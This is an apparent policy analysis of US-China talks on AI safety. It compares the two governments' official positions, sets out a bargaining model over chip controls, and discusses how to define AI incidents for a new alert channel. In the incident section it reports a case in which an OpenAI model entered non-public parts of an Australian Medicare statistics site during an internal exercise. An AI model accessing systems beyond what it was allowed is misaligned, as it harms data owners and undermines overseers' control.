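Relaxing a chip control is probably the least useful of these as a signal. Beijing wants it most, but an American government with no interest in safety might also do it to help Nvidia or get a better deal on rare earths. A warning about flaws in Chinese networks would be more convincing because China's engineers could check that the flaws were real, though they still couldn't tell what the Americans had held back.

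Some misreadings have already happened or nearly happened. In June 2026, Anthropic called for a slowdown or pause, days after it reportedly filed for a stock market listing at a valuation close to $1 trillion. According to Fudan University, outside observers connected the two. They could have been right, but a company about to list also takes a risk by telling investors that its main product may need to stop.

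Calls for restraint can also have motives other than safety. Fortune (2025) reported that China's planning agency warned against disorderly competition in AI in August 2025. The agency was mainly worried about wasteful investment, though a hopeful foreign observer could have read the warning as concern about safety.

Chinese discussions about limiting foreign access to the country's best models can also be read in two ways. In *China's AI Has a Winning Formula. America, Don't Panic*, Jason Hsu of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, wrote that China's generosity with its models "was always temporary". On that reading, Beijing is protecting an asset. It could also be keeping a dangerous tool from criminals, as American critics of open-weight models have asked developers to do. The safety explanation would be more believable if Beijing also withheld the models from risky users at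 home.

### Mixed motives

Real governments rarely fit the example's division into sincere and insincere states. American officials can fear runaway agents and also want to stay ahead of China, while Chinese officials can share that fear and also want chips. Proof of a selfish motive therefore doesn't show that the safety concern is insincere.

If Washington began reviewing the most powerful American models before release, American companies would slow down and Chinese ones would gain on them. Geopolitechs points out that American officials would then have a strong reason to want similar reviews in China. Those reviews would protect the American lead, as Chinese critics suspect, but they could also stop a Chinese model from helping a terrorist make a virus that would kill people in Wuhan. Beijing would have to decide whether that protection was worth delaying Chinese models, and American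 motives would hardly affect the answer.

A practical test of a proposal is whether it would still be worth accepting if the other side cared only about itself. An exchange of methods for testing models would probably pass. The former American officials who hoped to learn about Chinese weaknesses would, by asking, reveal some of their own concerns to Chinese officials. A column in the Jewish World Review defined success similarly, as each side seeing enough of the other's fears to keep suspicion from becoming an excuse for recklessness.

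Other proposals fail the test. Joint testing that gave Americans access to a model's weights, code and training data could be used for spying, as some Chinese experts fear, so Beijing would need a good deal of trust before allowing it. Washington would need similar trust to exchange chips for safety promises, since it could not take back the chips if China suddenly abandoned its promises. Carnegie Endowment researchers think Washington should reject any such exchange.

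## Where the official positions agree

Outsiders can compare what the two governments have put in writing, even though neither can easily prove its good faith. Researchers have done this several times since 2024 and reached quite different results, partly because they defined "agreement" differently.

The two governments' official positions can agree in three ways. They may use the same word, such as "trustworthy", which each can define as it likes. They may describe the same harm, such as an amateur making a dangerous virus with a chatbot's help. Or they may propose the same measure, such as testing whether a chatbot can give that help before it is released. A shared measure is the most useful to negotiators, but two governments can both want tests and still look for different dangers.

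### The main comparison of documents

In *Promising Topics for U.S.–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025), Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues compared 30 Chinese and 14 American documents in their original languages. Between April and June 2024, they coded each document for the risks it described and the ways of governing AI it proposed, using categories adapted from AGORA, a database of AI policies. They then graded the overlap on each topic as strong, moderate or weak.

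The two sides' positions overlapped strongly or moderately on several topics, including concern about opaque algorithms and unreliable systems, support for involving many kinds of organisations in governance, and the use of AI itself to improve safety. They overlapped only weakly on requiring companies to disclose information about their systems. They also differed on testing for dangerous abilities. American companies had built this testing into their safety frameworks, while Chinese companies acknowledged the practice but had not systematically adopted it.

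The set included companies' governance documents as well as government policies, so not every overlap is between official positions. It also had twice as many Chinese documents as American ones, so a topic had more chances to appear on the Chinese side, and its absence from the American side may mean little.

The timing matters more, because the coding ended about three months before TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, published its first list of AI risks, and seven months before Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. TC260's list closely followed American wording on weapons and cyberattacks. Anyone who repeated the coding in late 2026 would probably find more overlap on weapons and loss of control, and less on discrimination.

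### Later studies and Chinese ones

Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, reached a much gloomier conclusion. They measured how often two terms appeared within the same 15-term window in official texts from 2023 to 2025. Their score is 0 if the terms appear together as often as chance would predict, and 1 if they always appear together.

In the American texts, "safety" was closest to "robustness" (0.38) and "reliability" (0.34). In the Chinese texts, *anquan*, which means both safety and security, was closest to "stability" (0.24), followed by "testing" and "rights and interests" (both 0.23). Guo and Zhang conclude that the two governments regulate different things under the same name, and that technical adjustments cannot align their rules.

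Their American data are too thin to support such a strong claim. They counted "robustness" in only 15 windows, 14 of which also contained "safety". Because the window slides along the text, a single use of a word is counted in 15 successive windows, so "robustness" apparently appears only once in the American texts, right beside "safety". By the same arithmetic, "stability" appears about nine times in the Chinese texts. The Chinese result is therefore firmer, and it fits Beijing's concern with social order. But "testing" scored almost as high as "stability", which suggests that Chinese regulators also care whether the technology works.

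Chinese scholars who compare the two countries tend to find more common ground. In the Tsinghua University report *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Sun Chenghao lists loss of control, models that nobody can interpret, invented answers, help for terrorists, and deepfakes as challenges for both countries. In China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026), published during Xi's visit to Washington, he gave a shorter list of cyberattacks, biological risks and uncontrollable AI agents. Bessent suggested almost the same subjects for the dialogue within days. Sun favours cooperation and based his lists on his own judgement rather than a count, but the match with Bessent makes the shorter list more persuasive.

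Washington and Beijing disagree about manipulation, as their different views of political rumours show, but some lists of agreed risks include it. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), which the Geneva Centre for Security Policy republished from Forbes, names large-scale persuasion and manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control as the four risks that nobody disputes.

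Other research covers groups that do not set either country's official position. The Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy's *Beyond the AI Cold War* (2026) reports that local governments in the two countries are converging on similar solutions while the national governments move apart, but local governments do not negotiate at the AI dialogue. An earlier compilation, *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024), includes both official declarations and statements from unofficial meetings of scientists. Scientists at one such meeting in 2023 called on leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Neither government adopted the proposal, so it is not evidence of an official position.

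### Three texts that both governments backed

A joint text is better evidence of agreement than two separate documents, because both governments had to accept the same wording. The most detailed one on frontier AI dates from November 2023, when 28 countries and the European Union met at Bletchley Park in England. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) warns of "intentional misuse or unintended issues of control", especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology. It gives developers of unusually powerful systems a "particularly strong responsibility" for making them safe, including by testing them.

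The declaration largely supports Siddiqui and colleagues' coding of transparency. It encourages developers to be open about how they plan to measure and reduce dangerous abilities, but calls only for "context-appropriate" transparency, which lets each country decide how much to require. The countries therefore agree on the aim but very little on how much transparency it requires. The Chinese government had also endorsed testing, though Chinese companies had yet to adopt it systematically.

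The New Delhi declaration of February 2026 and a statement that APEC (2026) issued in July after a forum in Chengdu, China, have a different emphasis. *AI Impact Summit 2026* (Bhavsar, 2026) reproduces the declaration in full.

| Topic | Bletchley, 2023 | New Delhi, February 2026 | Chengdu, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Yes, by unnamed actors | No | No |
| Loss of control | Yes | No | No |
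| Testing | Yes, by developers | Only a voluntary collection of tools and benchmarks | Only "security assurance" for open-source projects |
| Reliability and robustness | Not by name | "Secure, trustworthy and robust" AI | "Reliable", "secure and resilient" infrastructure |
| Transparency | Yes | No | No |

The later texts refer to reliability instead of the specific dangers named at Bletchley. The New Delhi text does not contain the words "safety" or "risk", and the Chengdu text mentions risks without naming any. APEC's AI Initiative for 2026–2030, which leaders adopted in late 2025, had already promoted "secure, accessible and reliable" AI while acknowledging members' "different approaches" to policy.

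The Trump administration's dislike of "safety" probably explains part of this change. The forums also differed, since APEC is an economic body and the New Delhi summit mainly promoted wider access to AI. The missing topics do not prove that either government stopped worrying about them. By the autumn of 2026 both were again speaking of misuse and human control, though in separate statements.

### American positions that have lapsed

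Several positions Washington held in 2023 and 2024 are no longer common ground. When Trump revoked Biden's order, he also ended the duty to report safety tests and most federal attention to discrimination. Congress did not replace the order, and *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) notes that the United States still had no binding federal AI law in early 2026.

The United States and China also agree less than they did on involving many groups in AI governance, as Washington's vote against the UN's scientific panel showed. Trump's voluntary framework of June 2026 partly brought back testing.

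### Grading the five main candidates

#### Misuse by non-state actors

Both governments fear that criminals or terrorists will use AI to make weapons or attack computer networks, and describe the attacks in very similar language. Caixin Global's *As AI Risks Rise, China and US Search for Different Guardrails* (2026), a Chinese commentary, also finds that they share this concern.

The two governments agree on this harm but have not yet agreed on a measure against it. Their export controls have different targets, and neither has proposed a common limit on open-weight models.

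#### Loss of human control

Here too the governments describe a similar harm, but the evidence for the American position is less settled. TC260's warnings still stand, while the closest American equivalent was in the order that Trump revoked. The American concern survives in a weaker form, mainly in Bessent's remarks about uncontrollable agents.

Their remedies differ. TC260 wants circuit breakers for extreme situations, while the American plan mainly funds research.

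#### Testing before release

GCSP calls testing before release the strongest point of agreement. It seems at first to be the only possible point of agreement on which both governments favor the same measure. Both want someone to examine certain models before the public can use them, and Bessent expects the two sides to exchange testing methods in the dialogue.

The two countries test for different things, however. The American framework focuses on cybersecurity, and the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes it as "voluntary, contested, and incomplete". China requires security assessments for services that could influence public opinion. An American evaluator and a Chinese regulator could both report that they had tested a new model before release, even if the American had tested whether it could hack into a bank and the Chinese regulator had tested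 how it answered questions about the Communist Party's history.

Outside the regulators, Chinese and American methods for evaluating AI risks are becoming more similar. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites a finding that the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, now evaluates frontier risks in ways similar to American and British testers. But the Asia Society finds that Beijing still has no agency with clear authority to evaluate such risks. The laboratory's work therefore shows that Chinese experts can do these evaluations, but it doesn't show that the government requires them.

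Even an exchange of "best practices" could mean different things to the two sides. Researchers at Fudan University quote Bessent as saying in May that the United States would put American best practices and values into AI models and "roll those out to the world". Chinese officials may therefore suspect that the United States wants to teach its own practices rather than exchange them with China.

#### Reliability and robustness

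No area of agreement is less controversial than the need for AI to work reliably. Neither government wants a medical program that invents a diagnosis or a factory robot that fails when the lighting changes. Both use the same terms for these failures and face many of the same harms from them.

The United States and China have not adopted a common standard for how often an AI system may fail or how to measure its failures. Agreement on reliability would also do little to prevent terrorists from using AI, because a reliable model can still help someone plan an attack. Reliability is an easy subject to start with, partly because less is at stake.

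#### Transparency

Both governments object to models whose workings nobody can explain. But transparency can also mean disclosing information, and the governments have not agreed on who should receive it. Chinese inspectors can demand explanations from companies, and American officials could demand test results under Biden, but neither arrangement gave the other country any information.

The table summarises the grades as of late 2026.

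| Candidate | Same word | Same harm | Same measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse by non-state actors | Yes | Yes | No |
| Loss of human control | Yes | Mostly | No |
| Testing before release | Yes | Partly: the tests look for different dangers | In outline |
| Reliability and robustness | Yes | Yes, for ordinary failures | No common standard |
| Transparency | Yes, but not in recent joint texts | Yes, for models nobody can explain | No |

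### The objection that documents are cheap

A sceptic could accept all these grades but doubt that they matter, because governments can mention a risk without planning to act on it, and counting topics may give a passing mention the same weight as a firm position. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) examined 684 American federal documents on AI from January 2020 to January 2026. Most documents that mentioned a particular type of risk gave only limited detail about it.

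Joint texts can be just as vague. The Bletchley Declaration uses the word "appropriate" nine times, often to let each country decide how far to go. Six months after it was issued, the two governments still traded accusations in Geneva. They clearly agree on more in official texts than they are ready to promise each other.

The overlap between the two official positions is useful for choosing where to begin. If officials have one afternoon to discuss testing, for example, they could start with AI that finds and exploits software flaws. Both sides already describe that danger in similar terms, so they can move on to how to measure it. They would probably spend the afternoon arguing over what "disinformation" means if they started there instead.

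James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, made a similar distinction at a Brookings event in October. In China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), he rejects arms control as a model for now because the two countries perceive risks differently and lack the necessary data. He thinks standards, principles and guidelines are more realistic subjects for talks.

Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, also considers binding agreements unlikely for now but wants the governments to share approaches to testing. He argues that detailed conversations can show whether officials have thought seriously about a risk, even if nobody takes their promises on trust. A test for a dangerous ability can reveal how to build it, so Sheehan favours sharing techniques that add much more to safety than to capability, and keeping the discussion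 general where the details are too sensitive.

Shared vocabulary has led to an official commitment at least once. In Brookings' *How will AI influence US-China relations in the next 5 years?*, R. David Edelman recalls that defence officials in each country once suspected the other of putting AI close to nuclear launch decisions. He says years of unofficial talks and quiet diplomacy prepared the way for the presidents' 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons.

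## How the differences limit what talks can agree

The overlap between American and Chinese positions has so far produced one new arrangement, the incident channel, and by mid-November 2026 neither government had published a definition of an incident. Four obstacles help explain why they have not agreed on more. Each government can keep the other's most important subject out of the talks. One government may link issues that the other wants to keep separate. Vague wording lets both sides agree while postponing the dispute. And the officials at the talks often have no authority over what the other side cares about most.

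### The incident channel from New York to Shenzhen

In New York on 20 September 2026, Bessent proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents that could affect national security. He wanted "a shared vision of common goals and common threats", according to ABC News' *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China* (2026). Stanciuc reported that he presented the idea as a line of communication, not as anything like a treaty. Stanciuc also cited a Nikkei report that the American side planned to ask laboratories in both countries to share information about threats. Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted the proposal.

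Five days later the presidents agreed to create the channel. The published texts contain no request to laboratories and no longer limit the channel to national security. Greer said the summit had brought "no specific new AI developments" (Mills, 2026, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*). Trump said he would leave the regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is" and pointed to the Justice Department as the main guardrail.

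Bessent was more ambitious in his speech of 10 November. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reported that he wanted the dialogue to cover how to assess advanced models before release, keep human judgement in charge, and send rapid warnings. According to Sputnik, he said that the two countries were still setting up the channel for warnings and that the dialogue should also prevent misunderstandings between them. China's public summary of the dialogue includes the channel but not assessing models before release or keeping human judgement in charge.

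Both governments seem to have wanted the Shenzhen summit to produce some result on AI. In October, The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026) reported discussions about making AI cooperation one of the summit's outcomes. After the summit, BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the presidents had agreed to set "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. It also reported that, by Trump's account, they had discussed super intelligence with great interest without going into a specific definition.

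The guardrails report is hard to confirm. Xinhua's Chinese-language readout mentions neither guardrails nor the channel, though it reports that Trump proposed closer cooperation in farm products, energy and "super intelligence". The closest match is Bessent's claim the next day that the presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. "Minimum guardrails" may be a looser name for that agreement. Even if the phrase is accurate, nobody has said what the guardrails are.

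It is also unclear whether officials held the AI exchange that both governments had promised for November. 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026), a Phoenix Television report, said that Bessent planned to make superintelligence a focus of talks with Chinese officials in Shenzhen, so the two sides may have counted those talks as the exchange. But on 24 November, a picture caption beside an opinion article by Gilad Abiri in the Chinese magazine Caixin still described the next session as due that month. Neither government appears to have published an account of a separate session or announced that the channel is working.

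### Keeping the other side's main subject out

In talks between two governments, either side can keep a subject off the agenda by refusing to discuss it. That side needs no formal veto and does not have to give reasons.

Washington has openly limited what it will negotiate. Greer excluded chip controls from the New York talks, and American officials reject any move from the dialogue towards global rules. Beijing has not publicly refused to discuss testing or military AI, but it has not confirmed that either is on the agenda.

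*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* is the best public guide to what Beijing wanted from the November session. It was published by 玉渊谭天, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, and the account had spoken to people involved in the Chinese negotiations. The article lists three subjects: a shared way to classify and grade AI risks, rules for reporting incidents, and a wider framework in which China takes a full part and more countries are heard. Bessent could accept the first two fairly easily, but the third leads towards the kind of global governance that his colleague Kratsios has rejected.

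Blocking therefore better explains why the September text leaves out chips and the United Nations than why it leaves out testing. Before the May summit, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, said that the two countries should "check brakes before setting off". The newsletter aisafetychina noted the remark and read it as openness to a wide range of safety issues. Beijing may be ready to discuss testing but prefer not to list it among the results until it knows what Washington means by it.

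### Trading safety for chips

If neither government will concede on its main subject for nothing, they could try to trade concessions. The example below uses invented numbers to show why that is difficult. Each number measures how much better or worse off a government thinks it would be under an agreement than without one.

Suppose an alert channel alone is worth 2 points to Washington and 1 point to Beijing. Adding relief from the chip controls would lower Washington's total by 4 points, because it would lose part of its lead, and raise Beijing's by 5.

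| Agreement | Washington | Beijing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert channel alone | +2 | +1 | +3 |
| Channel and chip relief | −2 | +6 | +4 |
| Channel, chip relief and a Chinese concession | +3 | +3 | +6 |

The package with chip relief has a higher total value than the channel alone, but Washington refuses it because no American official gets credit for a gain that goes to China. Beijing would have to add a concession. If the concession were worth more than 2 to Washington, the package would be better for Washington than no agreement. But Washington could have had the channel alone anyway, and the concession would have to be worth more than 4 for the package to be better than that. Beijing could give up at most 5 before it too would prefer the channel alone.

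If Beijing loses exactly as much from the concession as Washington gains, as with a simple payment, the concession must be worth between 4 and 5. Two suspicious governments could easily fail to agree on something within that narrow range. A concession that Washington values much more than Beijing does would work better. China might, for example, make its companies test their strongest open-weight models for hacking ability and hold back any that prove too capable. If Washington gained 5 from this and Beijing lost 3, both would end with +3, which is better for each than the channel alone.

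The package's value to Washington also depends on whether Beijing would keep its word. If Washington thinks the chance is only 50%, a concession worth 5 is worth 2.5 on average, and the package gives Washington +0.5. It would do better to agree only to the channel. Because chips are hard to take back once delivered, Washington would need to be more than 80% confident, with these numbers, to prefer the package.

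Beijing could also refuse the channel unless it got chip relief. Washington would then compare the package with no deal, so a Chinese concession worth slightly more than 2 would be enough for it to accept. If the threat failed, Beijing would lose a channel worth only 1 to it.

In September Beijing either did not do this or did not persist, and it accepted the channel without any announced change to the chip controls. It has kept to the same approach since. On 16 November, the day Washington issued its new chip rule, a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry whether an American agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains would affect the coming summit. The spokeswoman Mao Ning criticised "closed and exclusive" circles in AI but said of the summit only that the two sides were in contact, China News Service reported.

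Chip relief may also be worth less to Beijing than the example assumes. Bessent said after Shenzhen that Chinese companies had placed few orders for the H200, the best Nvidia chip they can buy under licence, because China was building its own supply, according to AsiaOne. If he is right, more H200 licences would give Washington little to bargain with, and it would have to give up more by offering better processors. Suppose Washington still lost 4 from relief but Beijing gained only 3. Their combined total would fall, and no simple transfer from Beijing could make the exchange worthwhile for both.

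But the trade channel keeps such a bargain possible. In September, China's commerce ministry said follow-up work would continue through that channel, according to the Chinese state broadcaster.

### What would count as an incident?

By using the word "incident", both governments could agree in September without settling which events they would report. A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union was more exact. Each promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war, so an officer in either country could tell roughly which events it covered.

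Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, also compared the AI channel with Cold War crisis contacts. According to EconoTimes' summary, he argued that the two countries still lack shared criteria for giving notice and a common understanding of how to respond, so one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

Each government's documents and officials' remarks suggest the definition it would probably prefer. An American draft might cover a serious event in which one country's advanced model threatens the other's national security, for example by attacking a bank or helping terrorists make a weapon. It would leave out political speech. A Chinese draft would probably also start with models that escape human control, but TC260's list of AI risks gives Beijing reason to add threats to social stability. Beijing could use TC260's five risk levels to grade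 them.

Three descriptions of an incident are already public, though none is an official definition. They give different answers even to simple cases.

| Event | Could affect national security (US proposal, September) | Serious, and involves the reporting country's own model (Bessent, November) | A model escapes or goes out of control (Yuyuan Tantian, 玉渊谭天, October) |
|---|---|---|---|
| An American agent enters a closed part of a Chinese statistics site and takes no personal records | Doubtful | Depends on what "serious" means | Yes |
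| Criminals attack an American port with a downloaded Chinese model | Yes | Yes, if Beijing regards the downloaded copy as its model | No, because the model obeyed its users |
| An AI-made video starts a run on a bank | Yes, if the bank is large enough | Only if someone can tell which model made it | No, though Beijing's wider risk list would include it |
| A model finds a serious flaw in telecom software, but nobody uses it | Perhaps | Doubtful | No |

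The statistics site is closely based on a real case. In June 2026, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare statistics service during an internal exercise. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) reported that the Australian government did not learn of the breach until September. Beijing would very probably not have considered that prompt notice if the site had been Chinese.

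The port case fits Bessent's version less well. He described each government as reporting incidents with its own models, but Beijing would have no way of knowing what criminals were doing with a model they had downloaded. The first warning would have to come from the victim.

The governments would also have to agree on deadlines for warning each other. California's 2025 law on frontier models gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. China's rules on cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, give operators of critical networks one hour. A Chinese official used to the one-hour deadline might suspect a cover-up if a warning came on the third day, which an American official used to California's deadlines might consider quick.

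Yuyuan Tantian wants the two countries to decide how soon a government must report, what information it must share and what happens if it doesn't. Setting consequences would make reporting an obligation rather than a convenience. Bessent would probably resist that, since he had promised something unlike a treaty.

Other agreed or proposed phrases have the same weakness. The Chinese-language readout of the Shenzhen meeting uses *anquan* for the AI risks that Xi wanted to guard against, and the word can mean safety, security or both. Vagueness can be useful, since disputes over rumours or open-weight models might have prevented agreement on a precise text in September. But it postpones the argument until an official receives an alert and has to decide whether to believe it.

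### Officials who cannot deliver

Bessent wants to discuss checks on models before release, but he cannot promise on his own that every American company will submit to them. The American system for such checks is voluntary, and Trump has said he will leave AI regulation as it is. Bessent can still explain how American evaluators test a model.

Bessent also has only partial control over chips, because the Commerce Department issues the licences. He had earlier spoken of differences between the Treasury's views and those of the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. After Shenzhen he played them down, saying that all officials were committed to Trump's instructions. A Chinese negotiator would still have reason to ask whether Commerce would honour a promise made by the Treasury.

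Who has authority on the Chinese side is less clear. In July Quartz reported that Beijing was still deciding which ministries to send and wanted the AI talks to be technical rather than political. On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. In an answer carried by Beijing Daily, Mao Ning told the reporter to ask "the competent department", without naming it.

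He Lifeng is a vice premier and can make commitments on trade, but the Central Military Commission is responsible for military AI and the Cyberspace Administration for chatbot rules. A delegation of economic officials could therefore discuss human judgement in general terms but would have no power to decide how it applies to a drone.

The channel also depends on someone answering it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence ministry declined a call from the American defence secretary, although the telephone line worked. Even if a trade official answered an AI alert at night, finding engineers who could judge it might take hours.

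Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told the account Yuyuan Tantian that his state could get around slow national governments by trying cooperation first and building trust before others joined. Most leading American AI companies are based in California, and the state has signed non-binding climate agreements with Chinese authorities before. But the US Constitution forbids states to make treaties, and California has no say over chip exports or weapons, so its help would mostly be limited to safety practices.

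### Distrust, domestic politics or verification?

The talks still have some value. After the Washington summit, analysts cited by CBS News thought its working groups could keep disputes from escalating, even though the summit brought no major breakthrough. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an emergency, and even meetings with few results can help form one. But two months after the September agreement, the governments had published no new commitment on AI in a joint or matching text.

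Distrust is the usual explanation for the limits of the talks, but it explains only some of them well. It accounts for the lack of threat information exchanged between laboratories better than for the lack of an agreed definition of an incident, since governments that suspect each other have more need of such a definition, as Washington and Moscow did in 1971. Kyle Chan of Brookings, quoted by EconoTimes, thinks cooperation could begin with small exchanges of technical information that reveal nothing sensitive, but that distrust could hinder progress. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment consider scepticism about official AI talks appropriate because the 2024 Geneva meeting failed to produce meaningful progress.

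Domestic politics better explains why testing is still only a topic for discussion and not a requirement. Abiri proposes in Caixin that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. To agree on such requirements, Trump would have to accept new obligations for American companies. He resists these at home both because he dislikes regulation and because he wants to protect the American lead over China. More trust in Beijing might weaken the second objection but would not remove the first. Domestic politics also limits concessions on chips, which members of Congress from both parties would punish. In the bargaining example, if political damage to American officials lowered Washington's payoff by 2, it would cancel the benefit of the Chinese concession and leave Washington with +1, less than it gets from the channel alone.

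The difficulty of verification has probably mattered least so far, because neither government has publicly proposed a promise that would need much checking. The two countries could exchange testing methods or agree on a list of events to report without inspectors. A government could hide an accident that stayed inside its own laboratory, but if an AI agent broke into a foreign network, the victim might well discover it. Verification would become the main obstacle if the two countries tried to limit what their companies train or publish, and it is why Washington would want such high confidence before giving up chips.

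Lack of time may explain some of the delay. People on the Chinese negotiating side told Yuyuan Tantian that time had been very short in September and that the two countries had left specific questions for November. They may have settled some of those questions in private. The presidents' meeting in Miami in mid-December will be an early test of whether the two countries can agree, because they could define an incident without a new US law or inspections in China.
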